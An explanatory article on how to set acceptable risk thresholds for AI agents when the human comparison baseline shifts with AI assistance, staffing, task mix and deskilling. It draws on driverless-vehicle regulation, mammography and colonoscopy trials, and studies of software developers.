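# Setting acceptable risk thresholds for AI agents when the human baseline keeps improving

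## What is a human baseline, and why does it move?

A human baseline is a measurement of how people perform a task, used for comparison with a machine's performance. For AI safety, the relevant measurement is how often people cause harm. Regulators and companies deciding whether an AI system may work unsupervised often require it to be at least as safe as a competent person. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), automated driving must match or exceed a competent human driver's performance.

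A human baseline depends on what people can do, which changes as programmers, doctors and drivers increasingly work with AI or automatic safety aids. An AI system can therefore be safer than people working alone but more dangerous than people working with these tools.

### Rates, ratios and an invented example

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task without a person approving each step. Its rate of harm is the number of harmful events it causes divided by its exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could occur. The unit of exposure depends on the work: miles for cars, patients for doctors, tasks for software. The comparator is the group of people, or the other system, whose rate of harm we compare with the agent's. The risk ratio is the agent's rate divided by the comparator's, and a ratio below 1 means the agent is safer.

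At a hypothetical company, engineers make changes to a live database. Engineers working without AI (the unaided comparator) cause a harmful error in 10 of every 10,000 changes. The rate is 5 per 10,000 for engineers using their usual AI assistants (the assisted comparator) and 8 per 10,000 for an agent working alone. We assume for now that these are the true long-run rates. If the company's rule is "no worse than people", the same agent passes when compared with unaided engineers, with a risk ratio of 0.8, but fails when compared with assisted engineers, with a ratio of 1.6.

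The choice of exposure matters too. If the agent makes five times as many changes a day as the unaided engineers did and causes four times as many harmful errors, it still passes against them, because the rule counts errors per change. A company that cares about the total number of errors has to limit it separately.

A human baseline is also hard to interpret without knowing the conditions under which people were tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI with human abilities, recommends giving people the same tasks, instructions and external tools as the AI system. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) requires developers who publish a human baseline to state how much time people had and what resources they could use, because a badly run human test produces an artificially low score, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. This reasoning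 applies to tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. When human performance sets the safety bar for an agent, a low score from careless or poorly equipped people instead makes the agent look safer than it is.

Some baselines fall between unaided and assisted. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, the 24 human experts used the same AI coding system as the models under test, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This restriction isolates the skill being tested, but the results don't show how well those experts would do on an ordinary working day. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) recommends comparing the agent with both a mature human-led workflow and the same workflow with AI help added. It also recommends counting human attention among the resources each workflow uses, so that the comparison includes the effort of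 any extra human review.

### Absolute and relative bars

An absolute bar sets a maximum rate of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

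A relative bar instead compares the agent with people, so their rate of harm sets the limit. In the database example, the agent would meet an absolute bar of 9 errors per 10,000 changes whatever tools the engineers had, but unaided engineers would not. Only engineers with AI assistants would meet an absolute bar of 6 per 10,000.

The relative bar spares regulators from naming an acceptable number of deaths, because society already tolerates some harm from people doing the job. There is also a humanitarian argument for it. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves found that introducing driverless cars when they are merely better than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. But if ordinary cars quickly make human driving safer, driverless cars that are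 merely better than today's drivers will save fewer lives than it seems.

The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed that automated vehicles be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government argued that international rules already use this standard and that nobody has defined a measurable higher one. It also expected a stricter standard to delay vehicles that would make the roads safer. It considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early deployments in Britain will be too small to support statistical conclusions, crash rates differ between types of road, and police records miss some collisions. Collision figures also arrive only after a vehicle has been authorised. Assessors would therefore judge how a vehicle behaves, for instance how well it anticipates hazards. The government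 believes that vehicles that drive like careful people will be as safe as careful people, but only later crash data can test that.

Blumenthal described this trade-off in a RAND talk, *Approaches to Assessing + Communicating About AV Safety*. She rated comparison with human drivers as strong conceptually and weak functionally, and absolute goals as the reverse. People immediately understand "as safe as a good driver," but applying that standard requires finding out how safe a good driver is on the same roads and in the same weather.

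AI developers also set relative thresholds, but usually for what a model enables people to do rather than how often it causes harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. For AI research, the comparison is with the output of OpenAI's researchers in 2024. These fixed dates keep the baseline from rising as AI improves. Novices today already have capable chatbots, so a new model might seem to add little by comparison. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach.

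### Four ways the baseline moves

Better tools are the most obvious reason the human baseline moves. In the database example, the same engineers cause harm half as often once they have AI assistants. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI was on average 19 percentage points more accurate than unaided people at answering questions. On a subset of 122 hard questions, people with AI help scored 38.3% and the AI alone scored 37.7%, a gap of less than one question. These figures measure accuracy, and harm may behave differently, but they show how much a comparison can depend on whether people have help.

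Whether an automated car looks safer than a human driver can depend on which car the human is driving. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a hypothetical fleet of automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than human-driven ones. The whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking, which most of the older human-driven cars lack. Switching on the computer driver makes the new car more dangerous than it is with a person at the wheel. The paper calls this a risk subsidy, because the benefit of one safety device offsets the harm that another feature adds. It also cites Noah Goodall's analysis of a real automation feature that needed constant human supervision. After adjustment, early adopters had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off, but they still did much better than the average American car.

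The baseline also moves when different people do the task. Suppose senior engineers make half of the company's unaided changes, with 6 harmful errors per 10,000, and junior engineers make the other half, with 14. The average is 10. If the company moves the juniors to other work, the human rate drops to 6, and an agent with a rate of 8 no longer meets the baseline, even though no engineer has improved. If the seniors leave instead, the rate rises to 14. Policy can also move the baseline by changing who is counted. Koopman and Widen note that a regulator might leave out drunk drivers, which would make the standard stricter without any change in how people drive.

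Companies tend to give agents the easy work first, which leaves people with the harder tasks. Suppose nine-tenths of database changes are routine and unaided engineers cause 5 harmful errors per 10,000 of those, but 55 per 10,000 on the difficult tenth, for an overall rate of 10. Once an agent takes over the routine changes, the engineers' recorded rate jumps to 55. An agent that causes 8 errors per 10,000 routine changes then appears about seven times as safe as people, even though its error rate is 60% higher than theirs was on the same work. Large differences in risk also occur in practice. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest.

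Finally, people may lose skills they no longer practise. An engineer who has relied on an assistant for years may do worse without it than they did before they had it. If the unaided rate rises from 10 to 13 per 10,000, an agent at 12 passes a test it would once have failed, even though it has not improved. The unaided rate also becomes odd to measure, because the tester has to observe people without tools they normally have, a condition that hardly occurs at work.

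The human baseline can therefore get worse as well as better. Tools usually raise the standard an agent must meet, while lost skill and a harder mix of tasks left to people lower it, and a change of personnel can do either. It is impossible to tell from a single recorded rate which of these has happened.

### What a measured rate can show

The three rates in the database example were true by assumption. A real tester sees only a sample, and when errors are rare, the count depends heavily on luck. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range around the measured result that, roughly, contains the true values reasonably compatible with the data. More precisely, if a researcher could repeat the experiment endlessly and compute a 95% interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value (Schumi and Wittes, 2011, *Through the looking glass*).

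Suppose a tester checks 10,000 changes by the agent and 10,000 by AI-assisted engineers, and finds 8 harmful errors by the agent and 5 by the engineers. The measured risk ratio is 1.6, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 4.9, so the agent could be half as dangerous as the engineers or nearly five times as dangerous. Because the interval includes 1, which would mean equal rates, the difference is not statistically significant by a conventional test. A company eager to deploy might then announce that its agent is as safe as engineers with AI, even though the agent in this example is 60% more dangerous. With 100,000 changes on each side and the same error rates, the interval narrows to about 1.1 to 2.3, which excludes 1, so the difference becomes statistically significant.

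Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors about this mistake. They cite a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, which enrolled 100 patients although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. With so few patients, the trial had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference the investigators considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval allowed for a gap in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five found a significant benefit, but the combined results showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

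More data narrow the interval, but Schumi and Wittes observe that only an infinite sample could show exact equality. A tester can instead set the largest acceptable shortfall in advance, called the non-inferiority margin, and check whether the whole interval falls on the acceptable side of that margin.

### Why medicine met the problem first

When no treatment for a disease works, a trial can give half its patients a placebo and count any benefit over it as progress. Once a good treatment exists, the placebo group has to go without it. *A victim of its own progress* (Lev, Borovoi and colleagues, 2026) describes migraine prevention as having reached this point. Newer drugs that block a signalling molecule involved in migraine have worked well enough for the American Headache Society to call them a first-line option in 2024, yet a typical prevention trial still keeps some patients on placebo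 for 12 to 24 weeks. The paper argues that this is now an avoidable harm in most such trials, and that researchers should usually test new drugs against existing ones and keep any placebo period short. Researchers in other fields already run many trials this way, often to show that a drug with fewer side effects or a simpler dosing schedule is not unacceptably worse than the old one. Comparing an AI agent with unaided engineers is roughly like comparing a new drug with a placebo. Once AI assistants are ordinary equipment, that comparison only shows whether the agent is better than a way of working the company has given up.

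## Which people should an agent be compared with?

Even without AI, error rates vary among the engineers at the database company. Seniors cause 6 harmful errors per 10,000 changes and juniors cause 14. Suppose engineers also make a fifth of these unaided changes carelessly, skipping a required check or working exhausted after a night on call. The careless changes cause 22 harmful errors per 10,000 and the rest cause 7, for an overall average of 10. The agent still causes 8 per 10,000, and whether that is "no worse than people" depends on which people the company compares it with.

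| Comparator | Harmful errors per 10,000 changes | Agent's risk ratio | Is the agent at least as safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average engineer without AI | 10 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Careful and competent engineer without AI | 7 | 1.14 | No |
| Senior engineer without AI | 6 | 1.33 | No |
| Engineer with the usual AI assistant | 5 | 1.60 | No |
| Junior engineer without AI, the only person on duty at night | 14 | 0.57 | Yes |

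Comparing the agent with the average engineer shows that there would be fewer errors if the agent took over a random share of the unaided work. But the average includes careless changes, so the agent gets credit for avoiding mistakes that the company already forbids. A company that would discipline an engineer for skipping checks may not want skipped checks to lower the bar for the agent.

Excluding careless work sets the standard the company expects of someone it trusts with the database. But it is easy to remove the careless errors and leave the careless changes in the total by mistake. That gives a rate of 5.6 errors per 10,000 changes instead of 7, which makes the agent look 43% more dangerous than careful engineers when it is 14% more dangerous. This mistake is hard to avoid with drivers, because police records show the crashes that drunk drivers cause but not the miles they drive without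 crashing.

The main argument for comparing the agent with experts is that a flaw in the agent can recur wherever the company runs it, while one engineer's bad habit affects only that engineer's changes. The drawback of such a strict standard is that experts don't do all the work. Juniors make half of the unaided changes, and an agent with a rate of 8 would improve on their rate of 14 even though it is worse than the seniors' 6.

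Assisted engineers are the strictest comparison in the table. Their rate of 5 includes their own errors and those the assistant introduces that they miss. The agent's rate is 8, so if it runs on the same AI model as the assistant, removing the engineer adds roughly three harmful errors per 10,000 changes.

### Who would do the work otherwise?

Whether a particular use of the agent will reduce harm depends on who would do the task if the agent did not, so it can't be judged from any of these averages. During the day the company has engineers with AI assistants, so giving their changes to the agent adds 3 errors per 10,000 changes. At night the only person on duty is a junior engineer without an assistant, so using the agent prevents 6 errors per 10,000.

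If the agent works day and night, the company can combine the two comparisons. Suppose a share *s* of the agent's changes would otherwise go to the unaided junior and the rest to assisted engineers. Without the agent, the error rate would be 5 + 9*s* per 10,000, which equals the agent's rate of 8 when *s* is one-third. The agent therefore reduces errors if more than a third of its work would otherwise go to the junior, provided that day and night changes are equally difficult.

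Sometimes nobody would do the work if the agent didn't, so the agent's errors should be compared with the harm of leaving it undone. For example, a small charity with no engineers may leave a security update uninstalled for months. If attackers would exploit the missing update in 30 of every 10,000 such cases, an agent that prevents those attacks and causes 8 harmful errors per 10,000 installations is a clear improvement. But if the change only tidies up column names, leaving it undone harms nobody, and all 8 errors are additional harm. The risk ratio is undefined in that case because the comparator's rate is zero, so the charity has to decide whether tidier names are worth the added risk.

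Comparing an agent with the people who would otherwise do the work is the right way to predict the effect of deploying it, but a company can manipulate this comparison. If it cancels its engineers' AI assistants or leaves a junior engineer alone at night, the human baseline gets worse and its agent becomes easier to approve. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring companies to record, before testing an agent, who does the work, and to justify any recent cuts in staff or tools.

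Another objection is fairness. A clinic with no doctor could use a medical agent that a well-staffed hospital would reject, so patients with the worst care would get the weakest protection. The clinic could reply that its patients would still be better off than with no care. That is a good reply while no doctor is available, but not if the agent is the reason nobody hires one.

### The Law Commissions' three standards

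Lawmakers have worked through these choices most thoroughly for driverless cars. In January 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on reforming the law, published a joint report on automated vehicles. They had consulted on three possible standards, which they ranked from most to least demanding:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
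- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer, overall, than the average human driver

No standard won a majority. Of 89 respondents, 24 preferred the average driver, 22 the competent and careful driver, and 5 the driver who is never at fault in an accident. The other 38 suggested modifications or different approaches.

The competent and careful driver is a much stricter standard than the average driver. The Law Commissions observed that competent and careful drivers cause very few accidents, while the average reflects everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, drowsy or disqualified. Several developers still preferred the average. The software company Five AI warned that an initial standard set too high would be impossible to reach or prove before deployment, and would deny the public the benefits of automated vehicles in the meantime.

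Other respondents thought the public would never accept such a standard, and the Law Commissions explained why it might not. Society prosecutes bad drivers who cause deaths, and often imprisons them. If automated vehicles only had to match the average, some of their collisions could resemble those of drunk drivers, and regulators would have to treat those collisions as acceptable. The careless engineers' errors raise the same problem, though companies deal with those through discipline rather than criminal law.

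The few supporters of the fault-based standard favored it partly because they thought it was easier to measure. Read literally, the standard is strict, because a driver who never causes a fault accident has a fault-accident rate of zero. But such a driver may still fail to avoid crashes that other people start, which a careful driver would often prevent. That may be why the Law Commissions ranked the standard second.

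Respondents also said that the comparison should take into account the type of service and road, as well as the type of driver. An automated bus service should be compared with other buses, which are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole, and an automated vehicle on a motorway should be compared with other motorway driving. The Law Commissions added that the comparison should be with British drivers, since some American states and EU countries have more than four times Britain's rate of road deaths. An automated car could be safer than drivers in one of those places and still make British roads more dangerous.

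A good overall figure can also hide harm to particular groups. Transport for London reported that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were killed or seriously injured in the city in 2019, compared with 575 car occupants. A vehicle that protected its passengers well but hit more cyclists might still have a risk ratio below 1. The Law Commissions therefore expected any published standard to address the risk to existing groups of road users as well as the total risk.

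The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered the acceptable level of risk for automated vehicles a political question, so they did not choose a comparator themselves. They recommended that the Secretary of State for Transport publish a measurable standard, including a comparison with the harm human drivers cause in Great Britain. One of the stricter comparators they offered ministers was the pool of people legally allowed to drive, which excludes anyone unlicensed, disqualified, drugged or over the alcohol limit. That pool still includes tired and distracted drivers, so it sets a standard between that of the average driver and that of a careful one.

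### The two aims of the Automated Vehicles Act

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State to write a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes road safety in Great Britain better "than it would otherwise be." The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

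The first aim concerns how well the vehicles drive. The second is a version of the real alternative, because it compares Britain's roads with automated vehicles to the same roads without them. Once automated vehicles are common, nobody can observe the roads without them, so someone has to estimate what would have happened.

That estimate has to change as ordinary driving changes. *Automated vehicles*, the government's 2026 consultation, cites a target of 65% fewer deaths and serious injuries on British roads by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024. If human drivers achieved the whole reduction themselves and the amount of traffic stayed the same, an automated vehicle with half the 2022–2024 casualty rate would cause 50 deaths and serious injuries in 2035 for every 35 that human drivers caused over the same distance. Replacing those drivers with it would increase casualties.

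The two aims can also conflict within a single year. A driverless taxi might meet the first aim by driving as safely as a careful person, yet undermine the second by increasing casualties if most of its passengers would otherwise have taken the bus or stayed at home. Another might drive slightly worse than a careful person, failing the first aim, but prevent many deaths because its passengers would otherwise have driven home drunk. The first aim sets a minimum standard for how the taxi drives, while the second also takes account of the journeys it replaces or adds.

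Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "safely" if it does so to "an acceptably safe standard," and the Secretary of State must have particular regard to the safety principles when judging this. Neither of the principles' two aims is a numerical test that each vehicle must pass. The second aim will matter most after deployment, when the government has to monitor the vehicles and report on them every year. The Secretary of State can revise the principles, subject to the same two aims. A revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House votes against it, so tightening the standard doesn't require a new Act.

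### The draft safety principles

The Act allows a standard equal to or higher than that of careful and competent drivers. The June 2026 draft chooses the lower option, "equivalent", and describes it as a minimum. The government expects even this level to improve road safety, because the average across all drivers includes those who are impaired, distracted, or competent but careless.

People who wanted a higher standard told the government that careful and competent driving isn't a high standard even for humans, and is unambitious for machines with better sensors and faster reactions. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. Supporters of the careful and competent standard thought it reasonably balanced safety and early deployment. One respondent worried that overcautious automated cars might provoke people to drive more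 aggressively around them. In an earlier government consultation, 56% supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it.

Part of the disagreement is about what "careful and competent" means. In government-commissioned workshops, people often found the phrase ambiguous, but accepted it more readily once they understood that it was stricter than "average." When respondents tried to describe a driver who was better than careful and competent, they listed many of the same behaviours. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a much more exact definition for lane-keeping systems, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. That is close to an expert comparator.

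Some people suggested avoiding the ambiguity by setting a numerical standard. They proposed requiring automated vehicles to cut collisions by a fixed percentage, or to perform as well as the safest x% of human drivers. The government rejected both proposals because the data to test them would be too scarce and arrive too late. The second would also be difficult to apply because most drivers have no serious crash in a given year, so a clean record doesn't reliably distinguish the safest drivers from the lucky ones.

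A safety standard without a numerical target still needs a comparator. Draft principle 10 applies when a developer uses human drivers, or data about them, to show that a vehicle is safe. The data should come from comparable places and circumstances, and should adequately represent drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey traffic rules. These requirements exclude more bad driving than the Law Commissions' pool of legal drivers does. They also make foreign evidence harder to use, yet the consultation relies heavily on American data about one company, Waymo. Much of that data compares Waymo's cars with the general driving population. In the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the Transport Committee was unconvinced that safety claims based on American cities would hold on London's complex roads.

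The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the industry association ITS UK supported the draft but called for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. The government promised in *Automated vehicles* to publish a response, but appears not to have done so by early December.

### The UN regulation

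The UN rules approved in June 2026 use almost the same comparator. As quoted in *Automated vehicles*, they require an automated driving system to provide, "as a general concept," safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver." The last legal step is a six-month period for countries to object, set out in a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

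Like the British draft, the regulation does not express this comparison as a number. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair explained during the negotiations that the regulation relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on manufacturers' safety management, their structured argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring on the road.

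Proposed guidance would leave much of the choice of comparator to manufacturers. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the idea of a competent and careful driver. They could model a reference driver, assess the vehicle's behaviour or combine several methods, and the guidance does not presume that any one approach is better. This flexibility suits countries with different roads and driving habits, but it also means that two manufacturers could meet the same requirement by comparing their vehicles with quite different people. The UN forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

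### Does the reference driver have driver assistance?

Neither the two aims in the British Act nor the draft safety principles specify what kind of car the careful and competent driver is driving. Principle 10 calls for data from comparable "circumstances," which might include a car's safety equipment, but the draft doesn't make this clear. The summary of the UN guidance doesn't mention driver assistance either.

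Thatcham Research, which tests vehicles for the insurance industry, has already proposed an assisted comparator to the Law Commissions. The comparator would be a competent person driving a car with the most advanced "Level 2" assistance available in the UK switched on. Level 2 systems steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The Law Commissions mentioned this comparator as a stricter option that ministers could choose.

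The strongest reason to choose this baseline is that it removes the risk subsidy Koopman and Widen described, because the human driver's car would also have modern safety devices.

However, many people drive cars without the most advanced assistance, and an automated taxi may replace trips in much older cars. Requiring the taxi to be safer than the best-equipped cars could delay its introduction even if it would reduce casualties straight away. Goodall's analysis also suggests that assistance doesn't always make driving safer, so a regulator would need to measure how safely people drive with each system before using it to set the threshold.

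The Act's second aim suggests a comparator between these two extremes. How safe the roads would "otherwise be" depends on the cars people would use, so driver assistance should count to the extent that people have it and switch it on. Its use may soon grow. McNamara (2026), in *2027 will be the UK’s year of the self-driving car*, reports predictions that Chinese manufacturers will flood the European market for advanced driver assistance. Thatcham's comparison is already about right for someone choosing between an automated car and a new ordinary one, but for a passenger whose other option is a ten-year-old minicab, the relevant comparator is that minicab and its driver.

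## How does AI assistance change human performance?

Comparing an agent with people who use AI sets a stricter standard only if AI makes those people safer. In the database example, we assumed that AI assistants halve the engineers' error rate. Real tools have helped with some tasks and not others, and most studies measure speed or accuracy rather than harm.

### Breast cancer screening

The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women, between April 2021 and December 2022, to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast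 cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the radiologists found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers discovered afterwards.

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
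| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms (women recalled who had no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Mammogram readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

This trial's closest measure of harm is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings because radiologists missed them or because they grew too quickly for screening to catch. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading narrowly met the trial's non-inferiority margin of 20%. The trial therefore shows that AI support is not much worse on this measure, but leaves open whether it is better.

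The gain in detection is clearer. Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. They found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have about the same number of cancers, yet the total was 420 with AI and 355 without. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing ones that would otherwise have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were "in situ", meaning that they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. The share of cancers found at screening therefore rose from 73.8% to 80.5% mostly because radiologists found additional cancers, not because fewer appeared between screenings.

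These figures affect how any later test of AI reading alone should be judged. Suppose a hospital tries a system that reads mammograms without a radiologist and finds 77% of cancers. If missed cancers are the harm, the system's risk ratio is 0.88 against two radiologists without AI and 1.18 against radiologists with AI. An earlier Swedish study, covered by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, found AI alone to be on par with two radiologists. That baseline is easier to match than radiologists with AI, and it is becoming less relevant because many Swedish regions have already started to use AI support, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

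At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, so it did not test an agent. It also did not measure the best that radiologists can do with AI. The hospitals used the software partly to save radiologists' time, and two radiologists reading every mammogram with AI help might have found more cancers. An assisted baseline therefore has to specify how much work people still do and which software they use. The software matters because it goes out of date. The women had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022, so the trial's assisted baseline was already several years old when the final results appeared in January 2026.

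### Automation bias

AI helps most when it catches mistakes that people don't. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) gives the example of a laboratory researcher who notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that notices 70%. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards. Radpour concludes that testers should judge the person and the AI together, and that an assistant with mediocre accuracy can still make a laboratory much safer.

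The calculation depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the AI's misses are independent of the researcher's. If the AI misses every hazard that the researcher misses, plus some others, the two together still miss 20%, the same as the researcher alone. The second is that the researcher keeps looking as carefully as before and acts on every correct warning.

People often trust a tool's output without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. A researcher may overlook a hazard because the AI did not flag it, or follow a wrong recommendation that they would have rejected if they had thought about it. Suppose the researcher relies entirely on the AI in a share *r* of cases. The pair misses 30% of hazards in those cases and 6% in the rest, so the overall miss rate is 6% + 24% × *r*. Once *r* exceeds about 58%, the researcher does worse with the assistant than without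 it.

Radpour cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

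The experiments in that analysis used AI systems that are now old, but the pattern complicates safety bars. As AI improves, it will be the better partner at more tasks, and human review may then add mistakes as well as remove them. An agent working alone could then be safer than people who use the same AI. Newer results suggest that the human contribution can at least become very small, as it was on the hard questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*.

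Trials of doctors using language models have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. All of them could use conventional resources such as medical reference works and web searches, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors gained little from using GPT-4 even though it scored 16 percentage points higher on its own than the doctors without it. In a follow-up trial in 2025, 92 doctors made decisions about treatment and care, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it.

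Both trials used a model that is now obsolete, and scores on written cases are only an indirect measure of harm to patients. Radpour also cites a clinical cohort study in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% after doctors received AI decision support. The study had no random assignment, so other differences could explain part of the drop.

### Colonoscopy and lost skill

Automation bias affects people while they use a tool, whereas deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, affects their work without it. Colonoscopy is well suited to studying deskilling because doctors often perform the procedure both with and without AI. The software highlights possible growths on the video as the doctor examines the bowel. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can become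 cancer.

The software usually improves performance at first, but not always. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that several randomised trials and meta-analyses found higher adenoma detection with AI, especially of very small growths. In one Italian trial, the detection rate rose from 40% to 54%. But in *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, a randomised trial published in January 2024, AI made no significant difference. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 43% without AI and 44% with it. The review also reports that doctors using AI remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which may mean more procedures that prevent no cancer. There are no long-term data yet to show whether finding more small growths saves lives.

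In August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas less often in colonoscopies performed without AI after the software came into routine use. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 of these examinations in the three months before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 in the three months after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling in its search, and lists several alternative explanations. The colonoscopy study had no random assignment and covered only a few months in one country, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have mattered.

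A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
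|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Their apparent lasting improvement (36.3%) disappears after adjustment for differences between patients and other factors. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software and lost no detectable skill afterwards, though their confidence interval is still consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. Some inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, including one who did only 14. An editorial on another study, by Okumura and colleagues, is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore a real possibility supported by one worrying result, but the evidence since then is mostly reassuring.

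If deskilling does happen, new software raises the assisted baseline while lack of practice lowers the unaided one. A system could then pass a comparison with unaided people without having improved. One that finds adenomas in 25% of patients would have failed against the unaided Polish doctors before the software arrived and passed a few months later. A regulator that always compared new systems with unaided doctors would therefore lower its standard whenever AI made doctors worse.

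The unaided rate would still be useful for measuring how dangerous a software breakdown would be, because hospitals then depend on doctors who can work without the software.

### METR's studies of software developers

Early trials of AI coding tools found large gains in speed. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) recounts a trial in which developers using GitHub Copilot completed a JavaScript exercise 55.8% faster than a control group. A later trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company found an average productivity gain of 26%, mostly among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

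METR, an organisation that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, tested experienced developers on their own work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each one.

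When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tools they liked or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they could not use generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models. They could still use search engines, some of which use AI behind the scenes, so the control condition was not entirely free of AI.

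In one study, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. Both estimates were off by about 40 percentage points, which is a good reason not to base a safety threshold on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

The study measured time, not mistakes. Most of the code had to pass strict review before it entered the project, and Becker and colleagues note that code accepted this way rarely contains flaws. A harmful change might therefore appear only as extra time spent on corrections.

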